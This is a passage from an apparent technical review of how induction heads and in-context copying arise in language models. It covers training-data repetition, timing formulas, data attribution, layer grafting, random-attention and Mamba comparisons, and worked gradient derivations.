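Exact repetition is therefore only part of what matters. Even when the researchers left repeated token pairs alone, accuracy at copying the input fell by 81.8%. The models could still learn the tasks from fine-tuning about as well as models trained with random noise, but they had mostly lost the ability to identify a task from examples.

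The experiment is weaker evidence of how this ability first arose, because the models had already had ordinary pretraining. Chen and colleagues chose to put noise where a pattern predicts a particular token because this trains a model not to rely on the pattern. The effect was also smaller in larger models, with average accuracy above chance falling by about 71% in the smallest and 38% in the largest. The researchers suggest that induction heads may help to predict parallel phrases, but they did not measure any heads.

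### How often a token pair repeats, and how reliably

Aoyama and colleagues measured the heads directly. They describe repetition in a text with two numbers, which can be calculated for the ten tokens "A B C D E F A B E F".

| Position | Token | Seen before? | Same next token as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | A B C D E F | no | – |
| 7 | A | yes | yes, B |
| 8 | B | yes | no, E instead of C |
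| 9 | E | yes | yes, F |
| 10 | F | yes | no, the text ends |

Frequency is the share of tokens that have occurred earlier in the text, which measures how often an induction head has something to copy. Here it is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before, which measures how often the copy would be correct. Here it is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

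The researchers trained 60 two-layer models on artificial sequences of 64 tokens. They drew the tokens using pair statistics from real web text, but set the frequency and reliability of repeats in the second half of each sequence. Induction heads formed only when both numbers were high enough. The fitted boundary is

$$P_B = 0.156\times P_A^{-0.378},$$

where $P_A$ is the frequency and $P_B$ the reliability. On this line, the fitted model predicts a best prefix-matching score of 0.5. A frequency of 0.4 requires a reliability of about 0.22, a frequency of 0.1 requires 0.37, and a frequency of 0.01 requires 0.89.

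Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, even though nine tokens in every hundred completed a repeated pair in both cases. After the swap, a model that always copied would be wrong nine times out of ten. This is good evidence that whether the heads form depends on how well the copying rule predicts, not just on the amount of repetition.

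The exact boundary doesn't apply to natural text. In web text cut into pieces of 64 tokens, about 17% of tokens are repeats, and only 7% of those are followed by the same token as before. This is far below the boundary, yet models trained on this text did form induction heads. One likely reason is that in the artificial sequences, every repeated token is equally likely to be followed by the same token as before. In real text, a rare first name may nearly always come before the same surname, while "the" can come before almost anything. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether uniform rates are a reasonable imitation of language.

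Their experiments on natural text support the same conclusion as those on artificial text. No induction heads formed in models that read at most 16 tokens at a time, and more than 95% of pieces of text this short contained no repeated pair of tokens. To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, they also kept all pieces at 64 tokens and varied how many contained a repeated pair. No heads formed when only 30% did. Above that level, more repetition produced stronger heads but did not reliably change when they formed.

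Other properties mattered mainly near the boundary. In fully artificial data with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if token frequencies followed Zipf's law and tokens fell into categories whose members had similar continuations. But if the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some other measures of copying rose in those models, and Aoyama and colleagues can't yet explain why.

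### Predicting when the heads form

The time at which induction heads appear depends on how much text the model processes in each training step. Let $B$ be the batch size, the number of text pieces per step, and $C$ the context size, the number of tokens in each piece. From 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, Aoyama and colleagues estimate that the heads begin to form after

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

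steps. Adding the size of the model to the formula did not improve the prediction.

For example, with 16 pieces of 256 tokens, $16^{0.37}$ is about 2.79 and $256^{0.62}$ is about 31.1. Dividing $e^{13.26}$ (about 574,000) by both gives a prediction of roughly 6,600 steps, or 27 million tokens. The average over three training runs was about 6,700 steps, though not all predictions are this close.

| Pieces per step | Tokens per piece | Predicted steps | Observed steps |
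|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

Doubling the context length reduces the predicted number of training steps before the heads form by about a third. But each step then covers twice as many tokens, so the heads form after about 30% more text.

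The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the number of tokens equals $U\times B\times C$ and $B\times C$ appears on both sides of the comparison. In a stricter test, the formula predicted the number of steps for models left out of the fit. It explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, depending on which models were left out. The researchers suspect that the formula breaks down for very long contexts, where a head has to find the right token among many more candidates.

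### Tracing one head to its training samples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the individual pieces of text that build a head. They adapted the influence functions that Ruis and colleagues had used, replacing the probability of an answer with a measure $f$ of how well one head copies and restricting the calculation to that head's own weights $\theta_h$. The influence of a training sample $z$ with loss $L(z)$ is then

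$$\mathcal{I}_h(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_h}f^{\top}\,H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}L(z).$$

On repeated random tokens, $f$ measures how much the head's output directly raises the score of the token it should copy. The gradient of $f$ shows which changes to the head's weights would improve its copying. Multiplying this gradient by the inverse of the curvature $H_h$ gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply.

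Suppose a head has only two weights, the gradient of $f$ is $(2,1)$, and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives $(0.5,1)$. A sample with loss gradient $(-2,0)$ then has an influence of $-(0.5\times(-2))=1$. Training on it increases the first weight, which improves copying. A sample with loss gradient $(0,0.5)$ has an influence of $-0.5$, because training on it reduces the second weight, which worsens copying.

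Chen, Luo and Pan applied this to four models from the Pythia family, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. In each, they chose a strong induction head and scored every training sample from the period when it formed, about 0.8 to 1.2 million samples. They then deleted or duplicated about the top 10% and retrained the models. Deletion delayed or weakened the head, and duplication made it form sooner. The same changes to randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. The experiment also worked for previous-token heads, the other half of the copying circuit.

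Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML files with nearly identical blocks of encoded data, LaTeX documents, program code, database rows and the string "Aczg" repeated many times. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the others in the same model, so they seem to support copying in general rather than one particular head.

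As a control, the researchers added text that matched the influential samples in subject area, unpredictability, and repeated strings of two and three tokens. This text helped the head less than the influential samples did, which suggests that the influence scores capture something beyond a count of repeated strings, but the comparison doesn't show what that is.

The influential samples were spread evenly over training. Samples from earlier or later stages worked just as well during the jump in the head's score, and the score still rose when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in that period. The jump must therefore come from how training uses a steady supply of useful text, not from a sudden increase in that supply.

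The researchers also tested whether the structure of the samples, without their content, was enough to raise induction scores. They had a language model turn the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest Pythia model into about 900 templates and write a program to generate text from each. Adding this text to the training data raised induction scores by 10% to 16% across the four models. In the largest model, it raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text from templates based on the samples most influential for that model. Text from short programs can therefore help build a head. This result is related to work on pretraining with procedural data.

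In this study, the timing formula also predicted too early a jump for one small model. Pythia models train on 1,024 pieces of 2,048 tokens per step, for which the formula predicts a jump at about 390 steps. In the 14-million-weight model, the jump came between about 1,200 and 2,000 steps. That model is smaller than any that Aoyama and colleagues used, so the timing may be independent of model size only above some minimum size.

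### Whether the text decides or only hastens the outcome

In the retrained Pythia models, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers had deleted the influential samples, duplicated them or left them alone, so these samples affected how fast the heads formed more than how strong they became. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the heads' final strength depends on the training text as a whole. This is plausible because the remaining 90% of the samples still contain many repeated names and phrases.

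Interventions that change more of the copying signal have larger effects. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) estimated how each head in a 3-million-parameter model would respond to a small increase in the weight of each training token. One of the main patterns in these responses linked the induction circuit to a particular group of tokens. Giving those tokens more weight made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less delayed or prevented it.

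In the clearest test at a larger scale, Şahin and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on 41.7 billion tokens but left out the loss at every position where the correct token completed a repeated pair. The models still read these tokens, 31.7% of the total, as context but were not trained to predict them. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A control that left out the loss at the same number of randomly chosen positions reached 93.5%. By the end of training, the altered model had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its copying accuracy was still 66% below the ordinary model's.

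Together with the failure to form heads in very short contexts, this is strong evidence that induction heads depend on repetition in the text. That dependence also explains why deleting a tenth of the samples only delays the heads. However, Şahin and colleagues didn't completely remove the signal that teaches copying, because a model can still learn to copy from tokens that are similar but not identical. When they also left out the loss for pairs of similar tokens, copying accuracy fell by 89%.

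The evidence about in-context learning as a whole is weaker. In the Pythia experiments, in-context learning improved when induction heads grew stronger and declined when they grew weaker. But Chen, Luo and Pan measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average loss over the first 50. Şahin and colleagues had found that this kind of measure mostly reflects copying, so it should change with the induction heads.

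On tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, however, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, the model trained without the copying signal did about as well as the ordinary model. It averaged 19.5% over 34 such tasks, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded examples containing the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The two models also acquired the ability at about the same time. At least some in-context learning therefore doesn't need strong induction heads.

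Repetition is also a simple kind of algorithmic structure, which a one-sentence rule can exploit. The experiments that measured heads mostly varied how useful that rule was, so they don't show that worked sums in a text produce heads that add, or that sorted lists produce heads that sort. Chen, Luo and Pan also traced induction heads in two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The most influential samples included tables of months and values and lists of phrases built on a common template, which suggests a more abstract kind of repetition. The researchers didn't retrain these models, so whether such samples cause the heads to form is untested at that size.

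## Which part of the network carries what was learned

Experiments on the training text show what makes an attention head form, but training changes every weight in the network. What the network learned could therefore be in the attention layers, the feed-forward layers, the embeddings or some combination. To find out which parts carry it, researchers have moved trained parts into untrained models, frozen parts at their random starting values, and trained networks without attention.

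### Moving whole layers

A model trained on ordinary text learns facts and procedures together, so it is hard to tell which of them a layer holds. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by first training models on procedural data, which contains no facts. The data included balanced brackets, lists to sort, lists to repeat and successive rows of a cellular automaton. After this warm-up, they trained small models, with two layers of four heads each, on a separate test task. They ran every combination of warm-up and test task with ten random seeds.

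In one task, "needle in a haystack", the model sees 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then one of the markers again. It has to produce the value that followed that marker the first time, which is a case of the copying rule. Models without a warm-up got about 10% right, and models warmed up on nested brackets got 98%. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each warm-up sequence. Shuffling doesn't change how often each symbol appears, so the gain must come from the order of the symbols.

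To find which layers carried the gain from the warm-up, the researchers copied only the attention layers into a new model and gave everything else fresh random weights. The clearest result comes from an earlier 2025 paper by the same group, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*. After a warm-up on repeating the input, transferring the whole model gave 18.8% accuracy on the recall task, while transferring only the attention layers gave 99.0%. The feed-forward layers had apparently learned something specific to the warm-up that interfered with recall.

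Jiang and colleagues also combined layers from different models. One warm-up, called Set, removes repeated symbols from a list and keeps the rest in order, and the other uses a cellular automaton. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Set, whole model | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
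| Set, attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Automaton, whole model | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Automaton, feed-forward only | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Set attention with automaton feed-forward | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

The main exception to the pattern is reversed addition, which puts the last digit of each number first so that the model processes the digits in the order in which a person carries. On this task, transferring the feed-forward layers or the whole model worked better than transferring attention. But the automaton's feed-forward layers alone did slightly worse than random weights, with large differences between seeds, while the whole model did much better. That gain seems to depend on both attention and the feed-forward layers.

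Jiang and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for these results. The first is that the warm-up might just teach the heads to attend sharply to a few positions, regardless of which ones. Training models with an extra loss term that rewards sharp attention did not reproduce the benefit. The second is that the warm-up might only bring the weights to a convenient size. Shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, caused a large drop in accuracy. In the 2025 forerunner, however, sorting and language modelling kept part of their gain after shuffling, so weight size explains some of the benefit for those two tasks.

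With real text, the best layers to transfer depended on the kind of text. Transferring only the attention layers worked best for Java code without comments, and transferring only the feed-forward layers worked best for natural language. Documented code and maths word problems, which mix the two, benefited most from the whole model. On C4, a large collection of web text, models that received all the layers from the warm-up needed 55% as much text as the baseline to reach the same loss, and models that received only the feed-forward layers needed 42%. This counts against the claim that attention carries the algorithms. It is also hard to explain, because many researchers think that feed-forward layers store facts, and bracket sequences contain none.

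All the weights keep changing after the transfer, so these experiments identify which weights are a useful starting point for training, but not which parts the finished model relies on.

### Grafting a single circuit

Moving every attention layer at once can't show which procedure helped. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, narrowed the question to individual heads. They trained "donor" models, each with 127 million weights and 144 heads, on one kind of data and then on English. Between the two stages they replaced the tokenizer, the embeddings and the output layer, so anything from the first stage that helped in the second must have survived in the layers between.

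The benefit is measured as the reduction in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, relative to models that started from random weights. After 10 million words of further training, the reduction was 45% for the best English donors, 37% for Turkish donors and 35% for German donors, so most of the benefit did not depend on knowledge of English. It was 20% for donors that had seen only the grammatical category of each English word, and 11% for donors trained on crossing brackets.

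The advantage of starting from the English donor grew while only that model had induction heads, and mostly disappeared once the randomly started model formed its own. The donor's induction heads also stayed in place. They appeared in nearly the same positions in three second-stage runs with different seeds, while three runs from one random starting point had no induction head in common.

Fittschen and colleagues then grafted parts of the English donor into an otherwise random model. They also "re-drew" the same parts inside the donor, giving them new random weights. The table shows how much of the donor's gain each model had after 30 million words, where 0% is the random start and 100% is the full donor.

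| Parts | Grafted into a random model | Re-drawn in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (the first layer) | 14% | 30% |
| Layer 0 and two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| Layer 0 and four induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| Layer 0 and all six heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| The six circuit heads without layer 0 | 15% | 59% |
| Six random heads | −12% | 97% |

The circuit with layer 0 is close to sufficient, and almost nothing remains without it. The random heads are an important control because they come from the same layers as the circuit's heads. They add 23 percentage points to what layer 0 achieves alone, compared with 65 for the circuit's.

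Layer 0 matters because its feed-forward layer adds much the same vector at every position. A previous-token head's attention must not depend on which tokens it is comparing, and the head can achieve this by building its queries and keys from this nearly constant vector. Removing the feed-forward layer's output lowered the best previous-token head's score from 0.99 to 0.03, while replacing the output with its average gave a score of 1.00. The copying circuit therefore includes a feed-forward layer, though it mainly needs a constant vector from that layer.

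### Building the circuit by hand

Grafted weights might still contain something specific to English. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues wrote a copying circuit into a random model. They used measurements of the donor's heads, such as their positions and the strength of their outputs, but copied no weights.

The previous-token head was the difficult part. In this architecture, the network marks position by treating each query and key as 32 pairs of numbers and rotating every pair by an angle that grows with position. Some pairs turn quickly and others hardly at all. If the query and key are built from a constant, the match score depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the two positions:

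$$\ell(\Delta)=\sum_{p=1}^{32}A_p\cos(\theta_p\Delta-\varphi_p).$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the speed of pair $p$, $A_p$ is its strength, and $\varphi_p$ is the angle by which the key leads the query. Setting $\varphi_p=\theta_p$ for the fast pairs makes each cosine peak at a distance of one. The slow pairs barely turn over short distances, so the researchers used them to subtract the fast pairs' score at a distance of two. The scores below are for eight fast pairs of equal strength, scaled so that their peak is 1.

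| Distance back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pairs alone | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| With the slow pairs | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.65 |

The subtraction helps because the constant is stronger at some positions than at others. Subtracting the same number from every score would not change the softmax. If the constant were 20% stronger two tokens back, the fast pairs alone would give that token a score of 1.04, and the head would attend to it more than to the token one step back. With the slow pairs included, the token's score is still 0, because the 20% increase multiplies a score of 0. The head's weights then multiply all the scores, so a token with even a small lead gets most of the attention.

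The induction heads use only the slow pairs for matching, so distance has little effect on whether two tokens match. These heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on prefix matching before any training.

After 30 million words of English, models with the hand-built circuit had a median perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a random start. That is 102% of the donor's gain, though the extra 2% is within the variation between seeds. The donor's head start therefore came from a procedure that a person could write down and install without knowing the language.

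This is the most direct evidence that attention carries a learned algorithm, but it covers one circuit in one small architecture. The graft includes all of layer 0 as well as the six heads, which together make up 7.7% of the model's weights. Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, and tested grafting and the hand-built circuit only after 30 million words.

The timing matters because the advantage doesn't last. After 300 million words, the English donor's model was only 0.8% ahead of the random start, which is within the noise, while the best bracket donor was 3% ahead. A head start on the copying circuit stops helping once the randomly started model has learned the same circuit from ordinary text. Too little pretraining can even do harm, since donors trained on only a million words of natural language did worse than a random start at every later budget from 10 to 100 million words.

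### Whether the gains last

The same fading may explain why other results have been hard to repeat. In 2025, Michael Hu and colleagues reported that a warm-up on bracket sequences let a model with a billion weights reach the same loss with 33% fewer tokens. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar tried this in six European languages, with two tokenizers, three model sizes and three random seeds.

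Their smallest models cover 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and type of bracket. The warm-up helped with all three seeds in 20 of these, hurt with all three in 6, and helped with some seeds but hurt with others in the remaining 22. It helped in seven of the eight English combinations. Only one setup, nested brackets of 128 kinds with Llama's tokenizer, helped in every language. A single run, as in the original billion-weight experiment, is therefore weak evidence of the size or even the direction of the effect.

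In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness, in the model without a warm-up. They reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from a warm-up on neural cellular automata (automata whose rule is a small random neural network). Then they reduced the spread of the random starting values in the embeddings from 1 to 0.02. This alone improved the perplexity of the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the warm-up no longer made a difference.

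Even with good starting values, the warm-up still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural language, as long as it was added on top of the usual training. By a billion tokens the benefit was gone. When total computation was fixed, the warm-up never beat using all of it on natural language. Even rereading the same 100 million tokens was a better use of the computation.

Stern and colleagues also found that models began to lose their ability on the warm-up data as soon as natural text replaced it. When 5% of every batch was warm-up data throughout training, the models kept the ability, but their predictions of natural language did not clearly improve. A model may still keep some circuits it learned from a dataset it has forgotten. For example, the English donor's induction heads stayed in place after a reset that made its old vocabulary useless.

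The main evidence on the other side comes from larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion weights. At 3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, models with a bracket warm-up still scored 1.2 to 1.6 points higher on average across ten benchmarks. At 7 billion weights, the average gain was 0.6 points. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text made little difference in their main experiments, so extra training steps don't explain the gain.

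These findings are compatible, because Stern and colleagues mainly measured prediction loss, while Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark scores. But Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the initial weights, so their gains might also shrink against a baseline with better initial weights. They also trained most configurations only once.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that useful warm-ups teach a model to retrieve a specific earlier position, which is relevant to attention. The warm-up on brackets improved models' ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text in all 12 combinations of model size and training text, but it produced a stable gain on a grammar test in only one. Earlier researchers had thought that brackets prepared a model for grammar because both have nested structure.

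The Set task supports their view, because a model can remove duplicates by remembering which symbols it has seen, without finding where they appeared. In models with 3 billion weights, a Set warm-up lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. But Jiang and colleagues found that the same task helped, including on web text. The amount of warm-up may matter, since Jiang and colleagues used a few million tokens and Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion.

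It is also unclear which heads would do the retrieving. In experiments by Fittschen and colleagues, the donor model trained on crossing brackets formed no induction heads, and the model initialized from it acquired them no earlier than a randomly initialized one did. What a model learns from brackets is therefore probably not this standard copying circuit.

### Attention with random weights

A more drastic test is to leave the attention weights untrained. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) does this in two ways. One version freezes the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else. The other mixes the positions in fixed random proportions that are the same for every text.

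| Model | Recall of a value | Repeated copying | Loss on Wikipedia text | Loss on educational web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% | 99.99% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Frozen queries and keys | 97.0% | 96.7% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| Fixed random mixing | 11.2% | 48.6% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

In the repeated-copying task, a model applies the copying rule to its own result. For example, it finds the token that followed "a", then the token that followed that one.

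Models with frozen queries and keys still formed induction heads. This is possible because a head's match score depends on the vectors it compares as well as on its query and key matrices. A random product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ will match some direction in the vector at position $i$ with some direction in the vector at position $j$. Training can't change that pairing, but it can change the vectors through the embeddings and earlier layers, which are outside the head's own query-key circuit. For an induction head, the vector at $i$ needs to encode the token at $i$ in the first direction, and the vector at $j$ needs to encode the token before $j$ in the second.

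A model with fixed mixing reads from the same positions in every text, so it can't find where a token last occurred, and it fails at recall. The copying rule therefore needs attention patterns that depend on the text, at least in a transformer, but the query and key matrices don't have to be trained.

Dong and colleagues describe the frozen version as competitive at language modelling. Its perplexity was about 12% higher than the standard model's on educational web text and about 34% higher on Wikipedia, so training the queries and keys still makes a considerable difference.

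Some tasks that look algorithmic don't need text-dependent attention. Models with fixed random mixing added ten-digit numbers without error and judged with 96% accuracy whether 40 brackets balanced. In both tasks the relevant symbols are always at the same positions. The test inputs were as long as the training inputs, so the results don't show that these models had a procedure that works for other lengths.

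Feed-forward layers mattered more for memorising. Dong and colleagues asked models to store about 262,000 random pairs, each worth 9 bits. The standard model stored all of them, or 2.98 bits per trainable weight. Models with frozen queries and keys stored 2.25 bits per trainable weight, and those with frozen feed-forward layers stored 1.13. Trainable attention therefore also adds to what a model can memorise, so the usual view that feed-forward layers store facts and attention retrieves them holds only roughly.

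### Learning from context without attention

*MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that networks without attention can learn from examples in a prompt on simple tasks, so attention is not the only component that can learn rules that use the context. In the regression task, the model sees pairs of a vector $x$ and a number $y=x\cdot\beta+\text{noise}$, and has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The weights $\beta$ are hidden and change with every sequence, so memorising the ones used in training is useless.

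With enough computation, plain feed-forward networks and transformers both came close to the lowest possible error. On several tests of relational reasoning, such as picking the odd one out, the feed-forward networks did better than transformers while using less computation. But plain feed-forward networks failed completely at regression with more than 26 examples. A Mixer, which alternates feed-forward layers that act across positions with ones that act across the entries of each vector, did not have this limit. Tong and Pehlevan don't claim that these results carry over to language.

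State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are a more serious rival. They process text in order and keep a fixed-size summary, called a state, whereas a transformer keeps a vector for every earlier position. Park, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* that such models matched transformers at learning regression from context and did better at finding the parity of a few selected bits. A hybrid of Mamba and attention outperformed both on tasks where each struggled alone. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports that Mamba seems to improve its solution from layer to layer, much as transformers do.

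Attention keeps a clear advantage in retrieval, even when a model has to remember very little of the text. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested the usual explanation for this advantage, that the fixed-size state of models like Mamba can't hold a long text. They told models whose phone number to find before showing them the phone book, so the models had to remember only one entry. Mamba models still did much worse than transformers.

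The cause lies in how Mamba decides what to remember. In simplified form, its state changes according to

$$h_t=e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1}+\Delta_t B_t x_t.$$

When the gate $\Delta_t$ is large, the model nearly erases the old state and writes in the current token, and when it is small, the state hardly changes. The model computes the gate from the current token's vector alone, so that vector must already encode whether the token is relevant to the question.

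Yarden and colleagues found that in ordinary phone books, this information took nearly ten layers to become clear in the vectors and several more to affect the gates. By then, many of the layers that should have stored the number had already skipped it. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. Increasing the gates for the number's ten digits, without changing the text, made retrieval almost perfect.

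So Mamba can retrieve a number, but it has to identify the number when it reads it, whereas an attention head can go back to an earlier vector when a later token makes it relevant. Together with the mixed results for recurrent networks described earlier, these studies suggest that in-context learning in general does not require attention, but that attention makes exact retrieval much easier to learn.

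### A separate part for copying

If attention heads copy because copying lowers the loss, a network that can copy by other means should have less use for them. *Copy-Paste Language Models* tests this by adding a pointer next to the output layer. The pointer uses queries and keys to choose earlier positions, and passes on the tokens at those positions directly. The final prediction is a mixture:

$$p(v)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{output}}(v)+\lambda\,p_{\text{pointer}}(v).$$

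The model sets $\lambda$ at every position. In "a b c a b", for example, the output layer might give "c" a probability of 0.3 and the pointer might give it 0.9. With $\lambda=0.7$, the final probability is $0.3\times0.3+0.7\times0.9=0.72$. Training uses only the usual next-token loss, with no separate signal for when to copy.

These models formed far fewer induction heads than ordinary ones and also retrieved better over long distances. Without the pointer, one version could attend to only the last 256 tokens in each layer. The pointer raised that version's average score from 14.3% to 99.4% at retrieving a seven-digit number hidden in texts of up to 64,000 tokens.

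The drop in induction heads is good evidence that they form because the task requires copying, and that another part of the network learns to copy instead when the design makes that easier. But the pointer is itself a kind of attention, so the copying rule has moved from one attention mechanism to another.

The wider improvements in these models are weaker evidence about copying, because they come mostly from a better training signal. An ordinary output layer compresses the signal from tens of thousands of possible tokens into a much smaller vector, and the signal loses over 99% of its size as it passes back through the layer. The pointer gives the signal a second route, and blocking that route removed most of the benefit. Models that read single bytes, and so choose among only 257 symbols, gained nothing from the pointer.

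## How gradient steps build the copying circuit

Gradient descent trains a transformer only to lower its prediction loss, which doesn't specify an induction head. For most abilities, nobody can trace how the gradient steps add up to a procedure. The copying circuit is the exception, because the first steps toward it can be calculated by hand.

### The first step on a value matrix

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) treats weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors. Multiplying the matrix by the first vector of a pair returns the second. To store the pair $(x,u)$, we add to the matrix the outer product $ux^{\top}$, whose entry in row $k$ and column $m$ is $u_kx_m$. If the input vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, multiplying by any one of them returns its partner exactly. If they are only nearly perpendicular, as random vectors with many entries are,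 the result also contains small amounts of the other partners.

A gradient step adds matrices of this form. Consider an attention head whose query-key circuit is still zero. Its match scores are all equal, so it attends equally to every position and reads the average $\bar x$ of their vectors. Let $W$ be its output-value circuit and $u_k$ the unembedding vector of token $k$. Token $k$ then gets the score $u_k^{\top}W\bar x$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If $y$ is the token that really came next, the derivative of the loss $-\log p_y$ with respect to the score of token $k$ is $p_k-1$ for $k=y$ and $p_k$ for every other token. By the chain rule, one gradient step changes $W$ by

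$$\Delta W=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(u_y-\sum_k p_ku_k\Bigr)\,\bar x^{\top}\Bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training texts. The first factor is the vector of the observed token minus the average vector that the model predicted. If a token follows certain contexts more often than the model expects, the step strengthens its link to the tokens in those contexts. Co-occurrence in the text therefore goes straight into the weights.

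Take a vocabulary of three tokens with one-hot vectors, and let $W$ start at zero, so the model gives each token a probability of 1/3. In the text "a b b a", the copying rule predicts "b", because "b" came after the earlier "a". Observed minus predicted is $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$, and the average context is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. Their outer product is:

| Change in the score of | per "a" in the context | per "b" | per "c" |
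|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| c | −1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |

From this text alone, the model would learn to predict "b" whenever it sees "a" or "b". But six texts have the same pattern, one for each ordered choice of two different tokens. Averaged over all six, the entries are 1/18 on the diagonal and −1/36 elsewhere. A learning rate of 36, unrealistically large but convenient, gives

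$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each token in the context now raises its own score and lowers the scores of the other tokens. One gradient step has produced a copying matrix, which is the output-value half of an induction head. For "a b b a", the model gives "a" and "b" a probability of 0.45 each and "c" 0.10. It has learned that the next token is probably one of those in the context, but not which one.

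The gradient step depends on how often the answer occurs in the context, not where, because uniform attention ignores order. The six shorter texts of the form "a b a", with "b" next, follow the copying rule just as strictly, but their average update is exactly zero because the answer fills one position in three, which is no more than chance.

### The steps that follow

Once the output-value circuit copies, it matters where the head looks. A small increase in the match score of position $j$ lowers the loss at the rate

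$$A_j\,\Bigl(u_y-\sum_k p_ku_k\Bigr)^{\top}W\,(x_j-\bar x),$$

which is positive if the vector at $j$ supports the right answer better than the average vector does. In "a b b a" the rate is 0.375 at the two positions with "b" and −0.375 at the two with "a".

Suppose that a previous-token head already exists, so that positions 2, 3 and 4 also record their previous tokens, "a", "b" and "b". The current token is "a". Position 2 adds 0.375 to the match between a current "a" and a previous "a". The contributions of positions 3 and 4 to the match between a current "a" and a previous "b" cancel, so the step creates only the match that the copying rule needs.

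Real training begins without a previous-token head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* works out how the circuit forms anyway, in a task where the model reads $N$ pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. The study follows three numbers that all start at zero:

- $\gamma$, how strongly the output layer passes on what the second head retrieves;
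- $\beta$, how strongly the second head matches the final item with the item recorded at each label;
- $\alpha$, how strongly the first head attends from each label to the item before it.

Training increases $\gamma$ first, because even an untrained head returns an average that includes the right label. That label makes up only about $1/(2N)$ of the average, so the time $\gamma$ needs is proportional to $N$. Then $\beta$ grows. The untrained first head gives each label a blend of everything so far, roughly $1/N$ of which is the item just before the label. The two small fractions multiply, so $\beta$ needs time proportional to $N^2$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have grown, the gradient on $\alpha$ is strong, and $\alpha$ grows quickly.

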